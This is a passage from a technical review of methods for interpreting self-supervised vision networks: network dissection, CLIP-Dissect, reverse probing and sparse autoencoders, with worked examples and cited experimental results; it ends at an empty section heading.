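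Testing the measure against segmentation as well would usefully show that it predicts segmentation, but not that it captures what both scores miss. For example, if a probe recognises cows by the grass behind them, a measure can predict the probe's accuracy very well without revealing that the features contain little about cows.

One reply to the objection is that many people only need prediction. A developer with a million unlabelled photographs may only want to know which of ten backbones is likely to work best, and agreement with accuracy is the right test for that. I think this reply answers the objection, but the developer still has to assume that a correlation found on labelled datasets will hold for their own photographs.

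 The pooled correlation for intrinsic dimension ranged from −0.76 on flowers to −0.18 on scenes, so that assumption is risky.

The other reply is to test measures on data whose contents are known. If a program generates images from a few chosen factors, such as position, size and hue, researchers can check which factors the features keep and whether the measure changes when one is lost. Kakati tested RankMe this way, and it rose while the networks were losing information about the factors.

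Neither Arputharaj and colleagues nor Mordacq and colleagues tested intrinsic dimension in this way. Arputharaj and colleagues used artificial data, but only artificial spectra, and the helix involves no network. A suitable test would train one network to keep hue and another to ignore it, then check whether the estimated dimension differs by one. A difference of one would show that intrinsic dimension can be used to count the factors that features keep. To identify those factors, researchers have to compare the features with properties that people have named.

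## Network dissection: matching single units to named concepts

Network dissection makes this comparison one unit at a time. In a convolutional network, a unit is one channel of a layer. It applies the same filter at every position in the image and outputs a map of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. If the numbers are high on trees and low elsewhere across many photographs, "tree" is a reasonable label for the unit. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) turned this idea into an algorithm in *Network Dissection*.

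A unit's activation map shows where in the image the unit is active, which a probe's accuracy does not. A probe that recognises cows by the grass behind them can score nearly as well as one that uses the animal, but the map shows whether a unit is active on the grass or on the cow.

### From activation map to label

The method needs photographs in which people have outlined and named the contents. Bau and colleagues merged several such collections into one, called Broden, which has labels for 1,197 colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The algorithm then takes five steps for each unit:

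1. Run every photograph through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all photographs.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the photograph by interpolation, and mark every pixel above the threshold as active.
4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are both active and labelled by the number that are either active or labelled. This is the intersection over union (IoU), the same measure that researchers use to score segmentation.
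5. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU if that IoU exceeds 0.04, and otherwise no label.

Bau and colleagues summarise a layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts its units match. Five units that all match "dog" count as one.

### What an overlap of 0.04 means

Suppose a unit has 10,000 active pixels in the whole collection, trees cover 40,000 pixels, and 4,000 pixels belong to both groups. The union is 10,000 + 40,000 − 4,000 = 46,000 pixels, so the IoU is 4,000/46,000, or 0.087, more than twice the threshold. If no other concept scores higher, the unit gets the label "tree", although 60% of its active pixels are not on trees and it is inactive on 90% of the tree pixels.

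The philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2023) objects to such labels in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. He calls the threshold surprisingly low and points out that even the best examples Bau and colleagues show have an IoU of only about 0.3.

This is partly because only about 0.5% of pixels are active, so the IoU must be low for any concept that covers much more of the collection than that. In the tree example, a unit with all 10,000 of its active pixels on trees would score only 0.25. A concept that covers more than about 12.5% of all pixels could not reach 0.04 even if all of a unit's active pixels fell on it, because 0.005/0.125 is 0.04.

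A unit with a low IoU can still be a good detector. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found a unit with an IoU of 0.09 for airplanes in a network trained to classify scenes. They used the unit's highest activation in each ImageNet photograph to separate the two airplane classes from all the others. Its balanced accuracy was 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing, even though the network had never received a label for an airplane.

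Bau and colleagues asked people whether labels from network dissection, and descriptions written by other people, matched the image patches that most activated each unit in AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers. They included only units that people had been able to describe. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the labels from network dissection and 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The labels are therefore fairly good for objects in deep layers and poor for the simple patterns in early ones. For example, network dissection labeled one unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines".

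### Many textures, few objects

The 2017 study dissected ten self-supervised AlexNets. Their training tasks, which predate SimCLR, included colouring grey photographs, solving jigsaw puzzles made from image pieces, and predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. Compared with networks trained on labels, they had many texture detectors but few object detectors.

The concepts that units detected depended on the training task. The colouring network, which received only grey images, had almost no colour detectors. The sound network had some object detectors, perhaps because recognising people and cars helps to predict the sounds they make. Bau and colleagues suggest that units come to represent the concepts that the training task requires. The digit experiments on SimCLR fit this idea, since the features left out a digit that the network did not need.

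Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, extended the study to 12 self-supervised networks and compared the number of object detectors with the accuracy of a linear classifier on other datasets. The two were positively correlated, but the supervised and self-supervised networks formed separate clusters, with more detectors and higher accuracy in the supervised one. Such a correlation may come mostly from the gap between the groups and reveal little about differences within either.

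The comparison of AlexNets trained on the same labels is more informative, because their detectors differed even though their accuracies were nearly equal. The standard version classified 50.0% of scenes correctly. A version with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's output during training, reached 50.5% but had far fewer detectors. A version without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training, reached 49.2% and had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors.

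### Rotating the axes

Bau and colleagues also applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. The rotation replaces each unit with a weighted sum of all 256 but preserves the information they carry together.

Two units are enough to show what this does. Suppose one is active only on trees and the other only on cars, and a rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2:

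| Pixel shows | Tree unit | Car unit | New unit 1 (sum) | New unit 2 (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tree | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| A car | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Something else | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

New unit 1 is equally active on trees and cars, so it matches neither concept well. New unit 2 still picks out trees. No information is lost, because the sum of the two new units divided by √2 is the tree unit, and their difference divided by √2 is the car unit.

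The same holds for any number of units. A linear probe can undo a rotation by adjusting its weights, just as it can undo the stretching that changes RankMe.

After the rotation, the layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. Smaller rotations removed fewer. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of unique detectors fell in both. To check that a network can learn from rotated features in practice, they froze the lower layers of a scene network and retrained the upper ones. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original features and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

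The drop after the rotation shows that training had lined up some concepts with single units. If nameable concepts lay along most directions in feature space, the rotation would have changed which concepts the units matched but not how many. Such alignment is possible because the network applies its non-linear step to each unit separately, which makes the original axes different from all others. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes during training, which would explain why the batch-normalised version had so few detectors.

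The original and rotated features support the same linear classifiers on every task, so linear-probe accuracy can't show what single units represent. RankMe and CKA can't either, because rotation leaves both unchanged.

The two sets of features contain the same information, yet one has five times as many unique detectors as the other. The number of detectors therefore measures how well concepts line up with the chosen axes, and a low number is not evidence that the concepts are missing. This difference in alignment hardly matters to someone who plans to train a linear probe on a frozen backbone.

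### Concept profiles of 13 self-supervised networks

The early self-supervised networks are long out of date. Mustapha, Khreich and Masri (2022), in *Inter-model Interpretability*, dissected newer ones, including MoCo, SimCLR, SwAV and BYOL, which matches views of the same image without contrasting them with other images. They covered 13 ResNet-50 models pretrained on ImageNet, plus a supervised ResNet-50 and one with random weights for comparison.

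They used the 2020 version of network dissection, which uses a segmentation network rather than human labels to mark 1,825 concepts in any photograph. It counts the top 1% of a unit's activations as active. Using the segmentation network avoids the cost of labelling but introduces errors, because the network's average IoU on objects is only 23.4%.

For each model, Mustapha and colleagues counted how many of the 2,048 units in the last layer matched each concept, and they call these counts the model's profile. Most models matched a similar number of concepts but used different numbers of units. The supervised network, for instance, matched about 90 concepts with more than 800 units, while BYOL and DeepCluster-v2 matched about as many concepts with fewer than 700.

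The profiles were compared using principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of counts that vary most between models. Three combinations accounted for 88% of the variation. The first mostly reflected the number of units matched to materials and parts, the second the number matched to objects, and the third the number of different materials.

They then correlated these combinations with the scores that Ericsson and colleagues had published for the same models:

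- Models with more units for materials and parts tended to do worse at many-shot classification.
- Models with more units for objects tended to do better at object detection when the score demanded precise outlines, but worse at few-shot classification.
- None of the combinations had much to do with estimating surface direction. Mustapha and colleagues suggest that this task needs features such as edges or depth, which the vocabulary lacks.

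These links are suggestive at best. The study covered only 13 models and compared three combinations with results on 15 datasets, so a few strong correlations would appear by chance even if the profiles were irrelevant.

In another test, Mustapha and colleagues combined the predictions of pairs of models on textures, aircraft and everyday objects. They found that models with very different profiles did not generally complement each other. This counts against the profiles, because combining predictions should help more when two models represent different concepts than when they are similar.

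Their explanation for the differences in unit counts is also hard to check. They propose that a model with many "car" units has separate units for wheels, mirrors and rounded edges, all of which overlap with cars, while a model with few has more abstract units. This is plausible, but the profile can't confirm it because it contains only the label "car".

### SimCLR below a random network

Both versions of SimCLR matched fewer concepts than the network with random weights, even though SimCLR-v2 was only about three points behind SwAV on the many-shot tasks of Ericsson and colleagues.

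The random network's matches were mostly to common concepts such as sky, floor and person. Mustapha and colleagues found no meaning in the images that activated these units most, and they attribute the matches to accidental overlap. But if a unit's activity were unrelated to a common concept, its IoU would stay below 0.01, because only 1% of its positions are active. An IoU above 0.04 therefore needs some real connection. A likely one is that random filters still react to simple properties such as brightness, and skies are usually bright. Units can evidently match concepts without training, so a count of detectors needs a random network as a baseline, just as a probe does.

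Mustapha and colleagues conclude that SimCLR encodes information differently from the other models. The rotation experiment shows how this could happen, since features with mixed axes would match few concepts and still support an accurate linear probe. It's less clear why SimCLR alone would end up with mixed axes. Its projector could undo any rotation of the representation, but that doesn't seem to explain the difference, because MoCo-v2 also has a projector and was among the models with the most concepts.

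A software mistake, such as scaling the photographs differently from SimCLR's pretraining images, could have the same effect by distorting the units' activations. Training a linear probe on the activations used for the dissection would help separate these explanations. If the probe did well, the activations would contain the information, and the axes would be the likely cause.

### Concepts outside the vocabulary

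A unit can also go unlabeled because no label exists for what it detects. Mustapha and colleagues found units that were active on pianos but had no match. Zhou and colleagues note that the corner of a room is hard to name and that the leg of a wooden stool is too specific, since a unit for it would overlap with only a small part of "chair". *What is Missing?* (2026) deals with units that activate when a concept is absent. A unit that is active wherever there are no trees would have an IoU near zero with "tree", so network dissection would miss the connection.

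CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, introduced, removes the fixed vocabulary. It uses CLIP, which turns both images and words into vectors that are similar if the word fits the image:

1. Take any set of photographs and any list of words, and compute the inner product of each photograph's vector with each word's vector. Each word then has a column of scores, one per photograph.
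2. Run the same photographs through the network under study, and record a unit's average activation on each.
3. Label the unit with the word whose column of scores best matches its activations.

The matching rule used in the last step makes a large difference. Oikarinen and Weng tested several rules on the output layer of a supervised ResNet-50, where the right label for each unit is the name of its class. Averaged over four sets of photographs, plain cosine similarity found the right class for 10% of units, and their preferred rule found it for 77%. That rule uses only the 100 photographs that activate the unit most, and ranks words higher if they fit these photographs better than they fit the top photographs of other units.

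CLIP-Dissect correctly named 58.05% of the output units of a scene network, compared with 43.82% for network dissection, when both chose from Broden's concepts. But output units are an easy case because training on labels ties each one to a named class, and a self-supervised backbone has no such units. In a separate check on 500 randomly chosen units, CLIP-Dissect's descriptions were a good match for 65.5%. CLIP-Dissect was also faster, taking about four minutes to label five layers of a ResNet-50, while network dissection took more than four hours.

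CLIP-Dissect can find a label when the photographs don't show the concept. Using a collection without dogs or birds, it found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog output units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird output units. It identified a heron unit from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. These results also show that the label depends on which images and words CLIP scores as similar. Oikarinen and Weng warn that the method may fail on subjects that CLIP handles badly, such as astronomical images.

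The method also loses the main advantage of network dissection, information about where in the image a unit is active, because it averages each activation map over the whole image. A unit that is active on the grass behind cows could get the label "cow" if most of its top photographs contain a cow.

Even a unit with no clear meaning has a best-matching word. *From Colors to Classes* (2025), which applies CLIP-Dissect to vision transformers, therefore labels only the units that reach a minimum similarity. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) does much the same and compares two versions of ResNet-50. The newer version had relatively more units for whole animals and fewer for parts of animals. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), automatic labelling had spread by late 2026 from single units to the features of sparse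 autoencoders and to circuits, which are groups of connected units that do a job together.

### How far to trust a label

With so many methods, researchers need a way to judge whether a label is good. Many only check whether it fits the images that activate the unit most. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the problem with this check using six photographs, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the first three, so the right label is "pet".

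| Label | Share of active images that fit the label | Share of images fitting the label that are active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Pet" and "animal" both fit all three active images, so checking only those images can't separate the two labels. Checking only the images that fit a label can't separate "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Of the four labels, "pet" has the highest IoU.

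Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by making correct labels too narrow or too broad and checking whether each score fell. Only five passed, including IoU. This supports the original choice of score, although they describe passing as necessary but not sufficient.

IoU still depends on the other settings. Zhou and colleagues varied the share of positions that count as active and found that a looser threshold tends to match units to more general concepts. At 0.5%, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses, but at a looser setting both matched the colour brown. The same unit can fit both "horse" and "brown" if it is most active on horses and weakly active on many brown things. The IoU cut-off of 0.04 matters less for comparisons, because changing it changed the number of detectors but kept the ranking of the networks stable.

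The number of photographs matters too. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived a limit on the error in a measured IoU. With C concepts and a probability δ of being wrong, the error is at most

√( log(2C/δ) / 2n ),

where n is the number of independent examples in which the unit is active or the concept is present. With Broden's 1,197 concepts and 95% confidence, keeping the error below 0.04 takes about 3,400 such examples. Broden has an average of 491 images per object. The formula describes the worst case, and images where only the unit is active also count towards n, so real errors are probably smaller. But the labels of rare concepts are clearly less certain than those of common ones.

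Yan and colleagues also drew repeated random samples from the photographs and relabelled the unit on each, which gives a set of possible concepts instead of a single label. A label that stays the same in every sample can still be wrong. They give the example of a chest X-ray network with a unit that seems to represent cloudy lungs but actually responds to markings that one hospital puts on its images. If the markings and the disease are linked in the same way throughout the test set, resampling will not reveal the mistake.

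### Whether stronger networks have clearer units

The 2017 study found more unique detectors in deeper networks. ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. This might suggest that units become easier to understand as networks improve.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people nine photographs that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. The experiment covered nine networks and 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses.

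Participants were right about 80% of the time for every network, compared with 50% for guessing. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%, but more accurate networks did not have clearer units. None did better than GoogLeNet, by then almost a decade old, and the two newest designs did slightly worse.

Even 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new photographs were the most extreme in all of ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for two of the networks with photographs from the 99th percentile of activation, which still activate the units very strongly, and performance fell sharply. Units that had been clear in the easier test were not reliably clear in this one.

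The two results can both be true because the studies measured different things. A larger layer has more chances to match a new concept, and the last layer of the ResNet in the 2017 study has eight times as many units as AlexNet's. When Bau and colleagues tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they got many more unique detectors with almost no change in accuracy. Zhou and colleagues list this advantage for large networks as one of the method's possible biases. Zimmermann and colleagues instead drew about the same number of units from each network and averaged their clarity.

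Seven of the nine networks were trained on labels and two on captioned images. None was self-supervised in the sense of SimCLR or DINO, so the experiment does not show whether units in self-supervised backbones are any easier to interpret.

### Removing units

Even a perfect overlap between a unit's activations and trees would not show that the network uses the unit to recognise anything. Freiesleben proposes two conditions for saying that a unit represents a concept. Network dissection tests only the first, that the unit is active when the concept is present. The second is that removing the unit impairs what the network does with the concept.

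In 2020, Bau and colleagues tested the second by setting units to zero in VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on labels to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They chose from the 512 units in the last convolutional layer and measured how well the network could still tell one kind of scene from all the others. To avoid choosing units that seemed important only by chance, they ranked the units by importance on training images and measured the drop in accuracy on new images. For ski resorts, the four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

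| Units removed | Ski resorts against other scenes (%) | All 365 scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| The 4 most important | 64.0 | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| All except those 20 | 77.7 | 2.1 |

Guessing gives 50% in the first column of scores and 0.27% in the second. Removing 20 units therefore almost destroyed the network's ability to recognise ski resorts and barely affected anything else. The pattern was similar for the other scenes. Removing the 20 most important units lowered average accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Units that were important for many scenes tended to match their concepts better.

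This is good evidence that recognizing each scene depends mostly on a few units, and that many of those units have sensible labels. It is weaker evidence that the labels are accurate, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by importance, not concept. A unit that responds to any smooth white surface would also match "snow" and matter for recognizing ski resorts.

Their experiment on a network that generates pictures of churches comes closer to testing the labels. They picked the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees and set them to zero. Over 10,000 generated pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, while the buildings stayed intact and the network filled in walls that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 "door" units added doors to buildings but rarely to trees or the sky. The labels were assigned before these interventions and correctly predicted their effects. Almost half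 of the tree area remained, so other units must also contribute to drawing trees.

Freiesleben is less impressed by removal experiments on classifiers. He cites an earlier one in which removing units had little effect on overall accuracy and lowered accuracy on individual classes by only about 8% on average. He also notes that up to 37 units in one ResNet match "airplane", and expects that removing them all would make the network only slightly worse at recognising airplanes. The ski-resort result gives some reason to doubt that prediction but doesn't refute it, because those 20 units were the ones whose removal did the most damage, rather than all the units with one label.

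The main question is whether units chosen only by their label matter as much as units chosen by their effect. One test would be to remove every "airplane" unit from a classifier, remove the same number of randomly chosen units from a copy, and compare how well each recognises airplanes.

Applying this test to a self-supervised backbone requires choosing how to measure the damage from removing units. The VGG-16 network classified images, so researchers could count its errors. A backbone such as SimCLR's outputs only features, so they would have to measure the effect on the pretraining loss or on a probe. Keeping the old probe would show which units it relied on, while a new probe trained after the removal could compensate by using other units that carry the same information.

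Network dissection also can't identify a group of units that represent a concept jointly, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. If 200 units together represented "tree", each might overlap too little with trees to get the label, and removing any one of them would have almost no effect. A linear probe could still find every tree.

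## Concepts spread over many units: reverse probing and sparse autoencoders

When many units represent a concept such as "tree" together, the concept may lie along a direction in feature space that matches no single unit. A random rotation of the features produces this arrangement, and so does superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has units. Suppose a layer has two units and gives three concepts directions that are 120 degrees apart:

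| Patch shows | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A tree | 1 | 0 |
| A car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| A dog | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Unit 1 is highest on trees and unit 2 on cars, but no unit is highest on dogs, so network dissection would find no dog detector. The dog direction still identifies dogs perfectly, since its inner product with the features is 1 for a dog and −0.5 for a tree or a car. This works only if the concepts rarely coincide, because a patch that contained all three would have features of zero.

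A concept can also lack a direction of its own. In the earlier example with four clusters, no direction separated red from blue, although every cluster had a single colour.

### Predicting the cluster from the labels

Laina and colleagues designed quantized reverse probing to detect such clusters. A reverse probe uses all of an image's labels at once to predict which cluster its features belong to:

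1. Compute the representation of every ImageNet training image, and sort the representations into K = 1,000 clusters with k-means.
2. Describe each image by a list of zeros and ones, one for each concept. The list combines ImageNet's human labels with labels from networks that recognise objects, scenes, materials, textures and a few other properties.
3. Train a linear model on most of the images to predict the cluster from this list.
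4. On the remaining images, subtract the model's average loss from the entropy of the clusters:

information ≈ H(cluster) − average of [−log q(cluster | labels)],

where q is the probability that the model gives to the correct cluster. The expected loss can't be lower than the true remaining uncertainty, so a poor model makes the estimate too low, not too high.

With four equally common clusters (red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles), the entropy is 2 bits. If the labels give only the shape, the best model splits its probability between two clusters. Its loss is 1 bit, which leaves 1 bit of information. If the labels also give the colour, the loss falls towards zero and the information rises towards 2 bits. A linear model is enough for this because it can add a score for "red" and a score for "square" to identify the cluster of red squares.

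The method can also miss clusters that depend on the labels in a nonlinear way. If one cluster held red squares and blue circles and another held the rest, the color and shape labels would determine the cluster, but no linear model could predict it from them.

### A different ranking

Laina and colleagues report the information on a normalised scale, shown here from 0 to 100. All models in the table have a ResNet-50 backbone. OBoW learns by predicting which local visual patterns an image contains, and PCL v2 combines clustering with a contrastive loss.

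| Method | Linear probe (%) | Reverse-probing score |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 75.3 | 68.7 |
| SwAV | 75.3 | 68.8 |
| MoCo v3 | 74.6 | 71.5 |
| OBoW | 73.8 | 71.5 |
| PCL v2 | 67.6 | 68.9 |

DINO's linear probe is 1.5 points more accurate than OBoW's, but its reverse-probing score is 2.8 points lower. PCL v2 matches DINO on reverse probing, although its linear probe is almost eight points less accurate. These gaps are much larger than the variation from repeating k-means, which had a standard deviation of about 0.1. The two scores still correlate strongly across all the ResNet-50 models, partly because the weakest models do badly on both.

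Longer pretraining can also raise linear-probe accuracy while lowering the reverse-probing score. For DeepCluster-v2, accuracy rose from 74.3% to 75.2%, but the reverse-probing score fell from 70.9 to 69.4, meaning the clusters became harder to describe with the available labels.

With vision transformers, DINO scored 81.5 and MoCo v3 scored 79.1, the reverse of their order with ResNet-50. However, this DINO model had trained for 800 passes through the data and the MoCo v3 model for 300.

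### What scene, material and texture labels explained

Laina and colleagues started with ImageNet's labels and added one group of concepts at a time to find out which properties the clusters reflect.

| Method | ImageNet labels only | Adding scenes | Adding materials | Adding textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v1 | 47.7 | +2.9 | +2.9 | +1.0 |
| SwAV | 61.9 | +1.9 | +2.0 | +0.2 |
| OBoW | 64.7 | +1.8 | +2.1 | +0.1 |
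| MoCo v3 | 67.7 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.4 |

Scenes and materials explained part of how most models group images, whereas textures added little. Adding labels can't reduce the information, so the estimated change of −0.4 must be an error. Gains of a few tenths of a point also mean very little.

MoCo v2 had two clusters of French horns that the linear model could not tell apart using ImageNet's labels alone. Adding labels for people and hands let the model separate them, because people appeared with the instrument in only one of the clusters. Scene labels similarly separated a cluster of volcanoes from one of mountains and creeks.

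The features may encode texture despite the small gains for it. ImageNet's labels already imply many textures, such as a zebra's stripes, and k-means groups images mainly by whatever varies most. For example, if features output 3 × shape and 1 × colour, k-means with K = 2 would split the images by shape, and colour labels would explain nothing about the clusters even though the features encode colour.

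### How the score depends on clusters and labels

The information rises with the number of clusters, K, so models should be compared at the same K. The ranking stayed mostly the same between 1,000 and 3,000 clusters, although BYOL rose and PCL v2 fell.

A score based on k-means might also favour methods that cluster during training. Laina and colleagues reply that MoCo v3, which doesn't cluster during training, ranked near the top, and that DeepCluster-v2 and SeLa, another clustering method, train with 3,000 clusters rather than 1,000. This is a reasonable defence, but clustering methods still generally scored higher than other methods with similar linear-probe accuracy. We can't tell from the ranking whether their features are easier to describe or the test favours them.

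The list of concepts also limits the result. A model may group images by a property that has no label, and its score will then be low even if a person would recognise the property immediately. The labelling networks also make mistakes. Laina and colleagues found their labels for an image's mood unreliable. They also applied the trained reverse probes to ObjectNet, a difficult test set of object photographs, without using human labels. For SwAV, the share of clusters predicted correctly fell from 45.7% to 17.7%. They attribute the drop to the different kind of image, but the labelling networks, the clusters or both could have failed.

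Labelling errors can even raise the score. If a labelling network marks every brown animal on grass as a cow, its labels will fit a cluster of grassy photographs better than correct labels would.

### Sparse autoencoders

K-means assigns each image to one cluster, so a photo of a person playing a horn on a beach needs a cluster for the whole combination. A sparse autoencoder describes the image's features as a sum of a few directions from a long list, so it can represent the person, the horn and the beach separately. It also needs no labels.

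Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use the standard version. Let x be a patch's feature vector. The autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c),

x̂ = Df + b,

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The columns of D are the dictionary. Each number in f, called a sparse feature here, gives the amount of one dictionary entry in the patch. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise

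‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fⱼ.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of x. The second, weighted by λ, penalises large values in f, which drives most of f's values to zero. A common variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values.

The penalty is lower for some dictionary directions than for others. In the rotated layer from the discussion of network dissection, a tree had the features (0.71, 0.71). A dictionary made of the two rotated axes reconstructs it perfectly, with sparse features of 0.71 and 0.71 and a penalty of 1.41λ. A dictionary entry along the tree direction also reconstructs it perfectly, with one sparse feature of 1 and a penalty of λ. Training therefore favours the tree direction, whichever axes the network uses.

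Training a sparse autoencoder doesn't name its features, so researchers usually look at the images or patches that activate a feature most and describe what they share, or ask a language model to do so. Stevens and colleagues trained dictionaries of 24,576 entries and compared DINOv2 with CLIP in this way. CLIP had a sparse feature that was active on Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana. The closest match in DINOv2 was most active on lamps. They conclude that learning from captions gives CLIP cultural concepts that DINOv2 lacks. That seems plausible, but if a concept is missing from one dictionary, that is only weak evidence that the model's features lack it, because training the autoencoder again can produce a different dictionary.

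### A dictionary of 32,000 entries for DINOv2

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a dictionary of 32,000 features for a medium-sized DINOv2 model. For each image, the model outputs 256 patch vectors, a class token and four registers (extra vectors that belong to no patch), each with 768 numbers. With at most eight features active per vector, the dictionary explained more than 88% of the variation in these vectors.

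The dictionary helps to explain what a linear probe uses. If x is approximately Df, a probe with weights w outputs approximately Σ fⱼ(w · dⱼ), where dⱼ is the j-th entry. Fel and colleagues measured an entry's importance by its average activation times w · dⱼ. Different tasks relied on different entries:

- Classification used the widest range of entries, probably in part because the probe has 1,000 outputs. For several classes, the top three included an "Elsewhere" feature, which was active everywhere except on the object.
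- For segmentation, all of the 50 most important entries were active along the outlines of objects.
- The entries for depth fell into three main groups, which responded to perspective lines, to shadows and to sudden changes in fine detail. Fel and colleagues found the groups by removing one kind of cue at a time from the images.

Hundreds of other sparse features were active only in the registers and reflected properties of the whole image, such as lighting or motion blur.

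The Elsewhere features complicate the example of cows on grass. When Fel and colleagues masked the object, the feature disappeared, so it depended on the object. Yet a map of such a feature would highlight the grass and suggest that the probe relies on the background. An activation map shows where a sparse feature is active, which may not be the part of the image that causes the activity.

### Changing one sparse feature

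Because each sparse feature has a direction, researchers can change it and observe the effect. Stevens and colleagues encode a patch, change one number in f, decode the result and add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. If fⱼ becomes fⱼ′, the new patch vector is

x′ = x + (fⱼ′ − fⱼ)dⱼ.

Adding back the error means that the edit changes nothing except the amount of one entry.

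In one test, Stevens and colleagues suppressed a "sand" feature in every patch of a photograph, then ran DINOv2's last layer and a linear segmentation probe. The probe relabelled the sandy patches as "earth, ground" or "water" and left the others almost unchanged. This is better evidence than a set of matching photographs because it shows that the probe's answer depends on the feature. However, they present examples like this one rather than a success rate.

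### How well the names fit

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tested explanations of sparse features from DINOv3. An AI model received an explanation of a sparse feature and two new photographs, and had to pick the photograph that activated the feature more. The photographs had similar overall features but activated the sparse feature very differently. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

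| Explanation | NABirds (%) | CUB, birds (%) | Cars (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Photographs with high activation | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Photographs with high and low activation | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| The same, plus edited images | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Written names were only a little better than guessing for birds and cars, where many properties occur together. In one case, the photographs suggested that a sparse feature responded to a pale tail, but the bird's pose or flight could also have explained the activations. To separate these properties, Gu and colleagues changed the feature and used a decoder to turn the edited features back into an image. Increasing the feature made the tail whiter.

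The edits were not fully reliable either, changing the sparse feature in the intended direction 64.4% of the time for patch vectors and 87.0% for class tokens. The test also excluded sparse features that were often active on the background, which probably removed most of the Elsewhere type.

Names may work better for broad categories. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), a language model judged automatically generated names for 100 of DINOv3's sparse features and ranked 83 of the names first. Some of those features corresponded to a combination of body part and type of scan, which is easier to describe than a subtle difference between birds' tails.

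A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activations accurately even when its features are hard to describe in words. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) divided photographs into 16 squares and captioned each square automatically. A language model used the captions and activations from five photographs to describe a sparse feature, then predicted the feature's activations in ten others. Each description was scored by the correlation between predicted and true activations. For DINOv2, the autoencoders explained 91% to 99% of the variation in activations, but their average scores were only 0.06 to 0.43.

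These figures need careful interpretation. The two best scores, 0.43 and 0.38, came from the only type of autoencoder with fewer than 1% of its sparse features active at once. In the other types, about 20% or 50% were active, compared with eight out of 32,000 in the dictionary of Fel and colleagues. The captions may also have omitted the relevant property. A survey of 16 people gave the automatic scores some support, with a correlation of 0.62, but the 95% confidence interval was wide (0.13 to 0.87) and the survey covered only two sparse features and 14 usable photographs.

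A random baseline is as necessary here as it was for single units. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained autoencoders for CLIP with ones that had random weights. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 had clearer meanings, but many in layers 5 and 7 remained ambiguous, and the trained features were not always clearly different from the random ones.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

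A dictionary that explains 88% of the variation can still miss an entire concept. In the network that outputs 3 × shape and 1 × colour, the variances are 9 and 1, so a dictionary with entries only for shape would explain 90% of the variation and contain nothing about colour. A linear probe on the original features would still identify every colour.

The training objective makes this kind of omission likely because it rewards the autoencoder for explaining variation rather than for covering more concepts. Running the same linear probes on x and on x̂ would reveal the loss of any concept that has labels.

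### Two runs, two dictionaries

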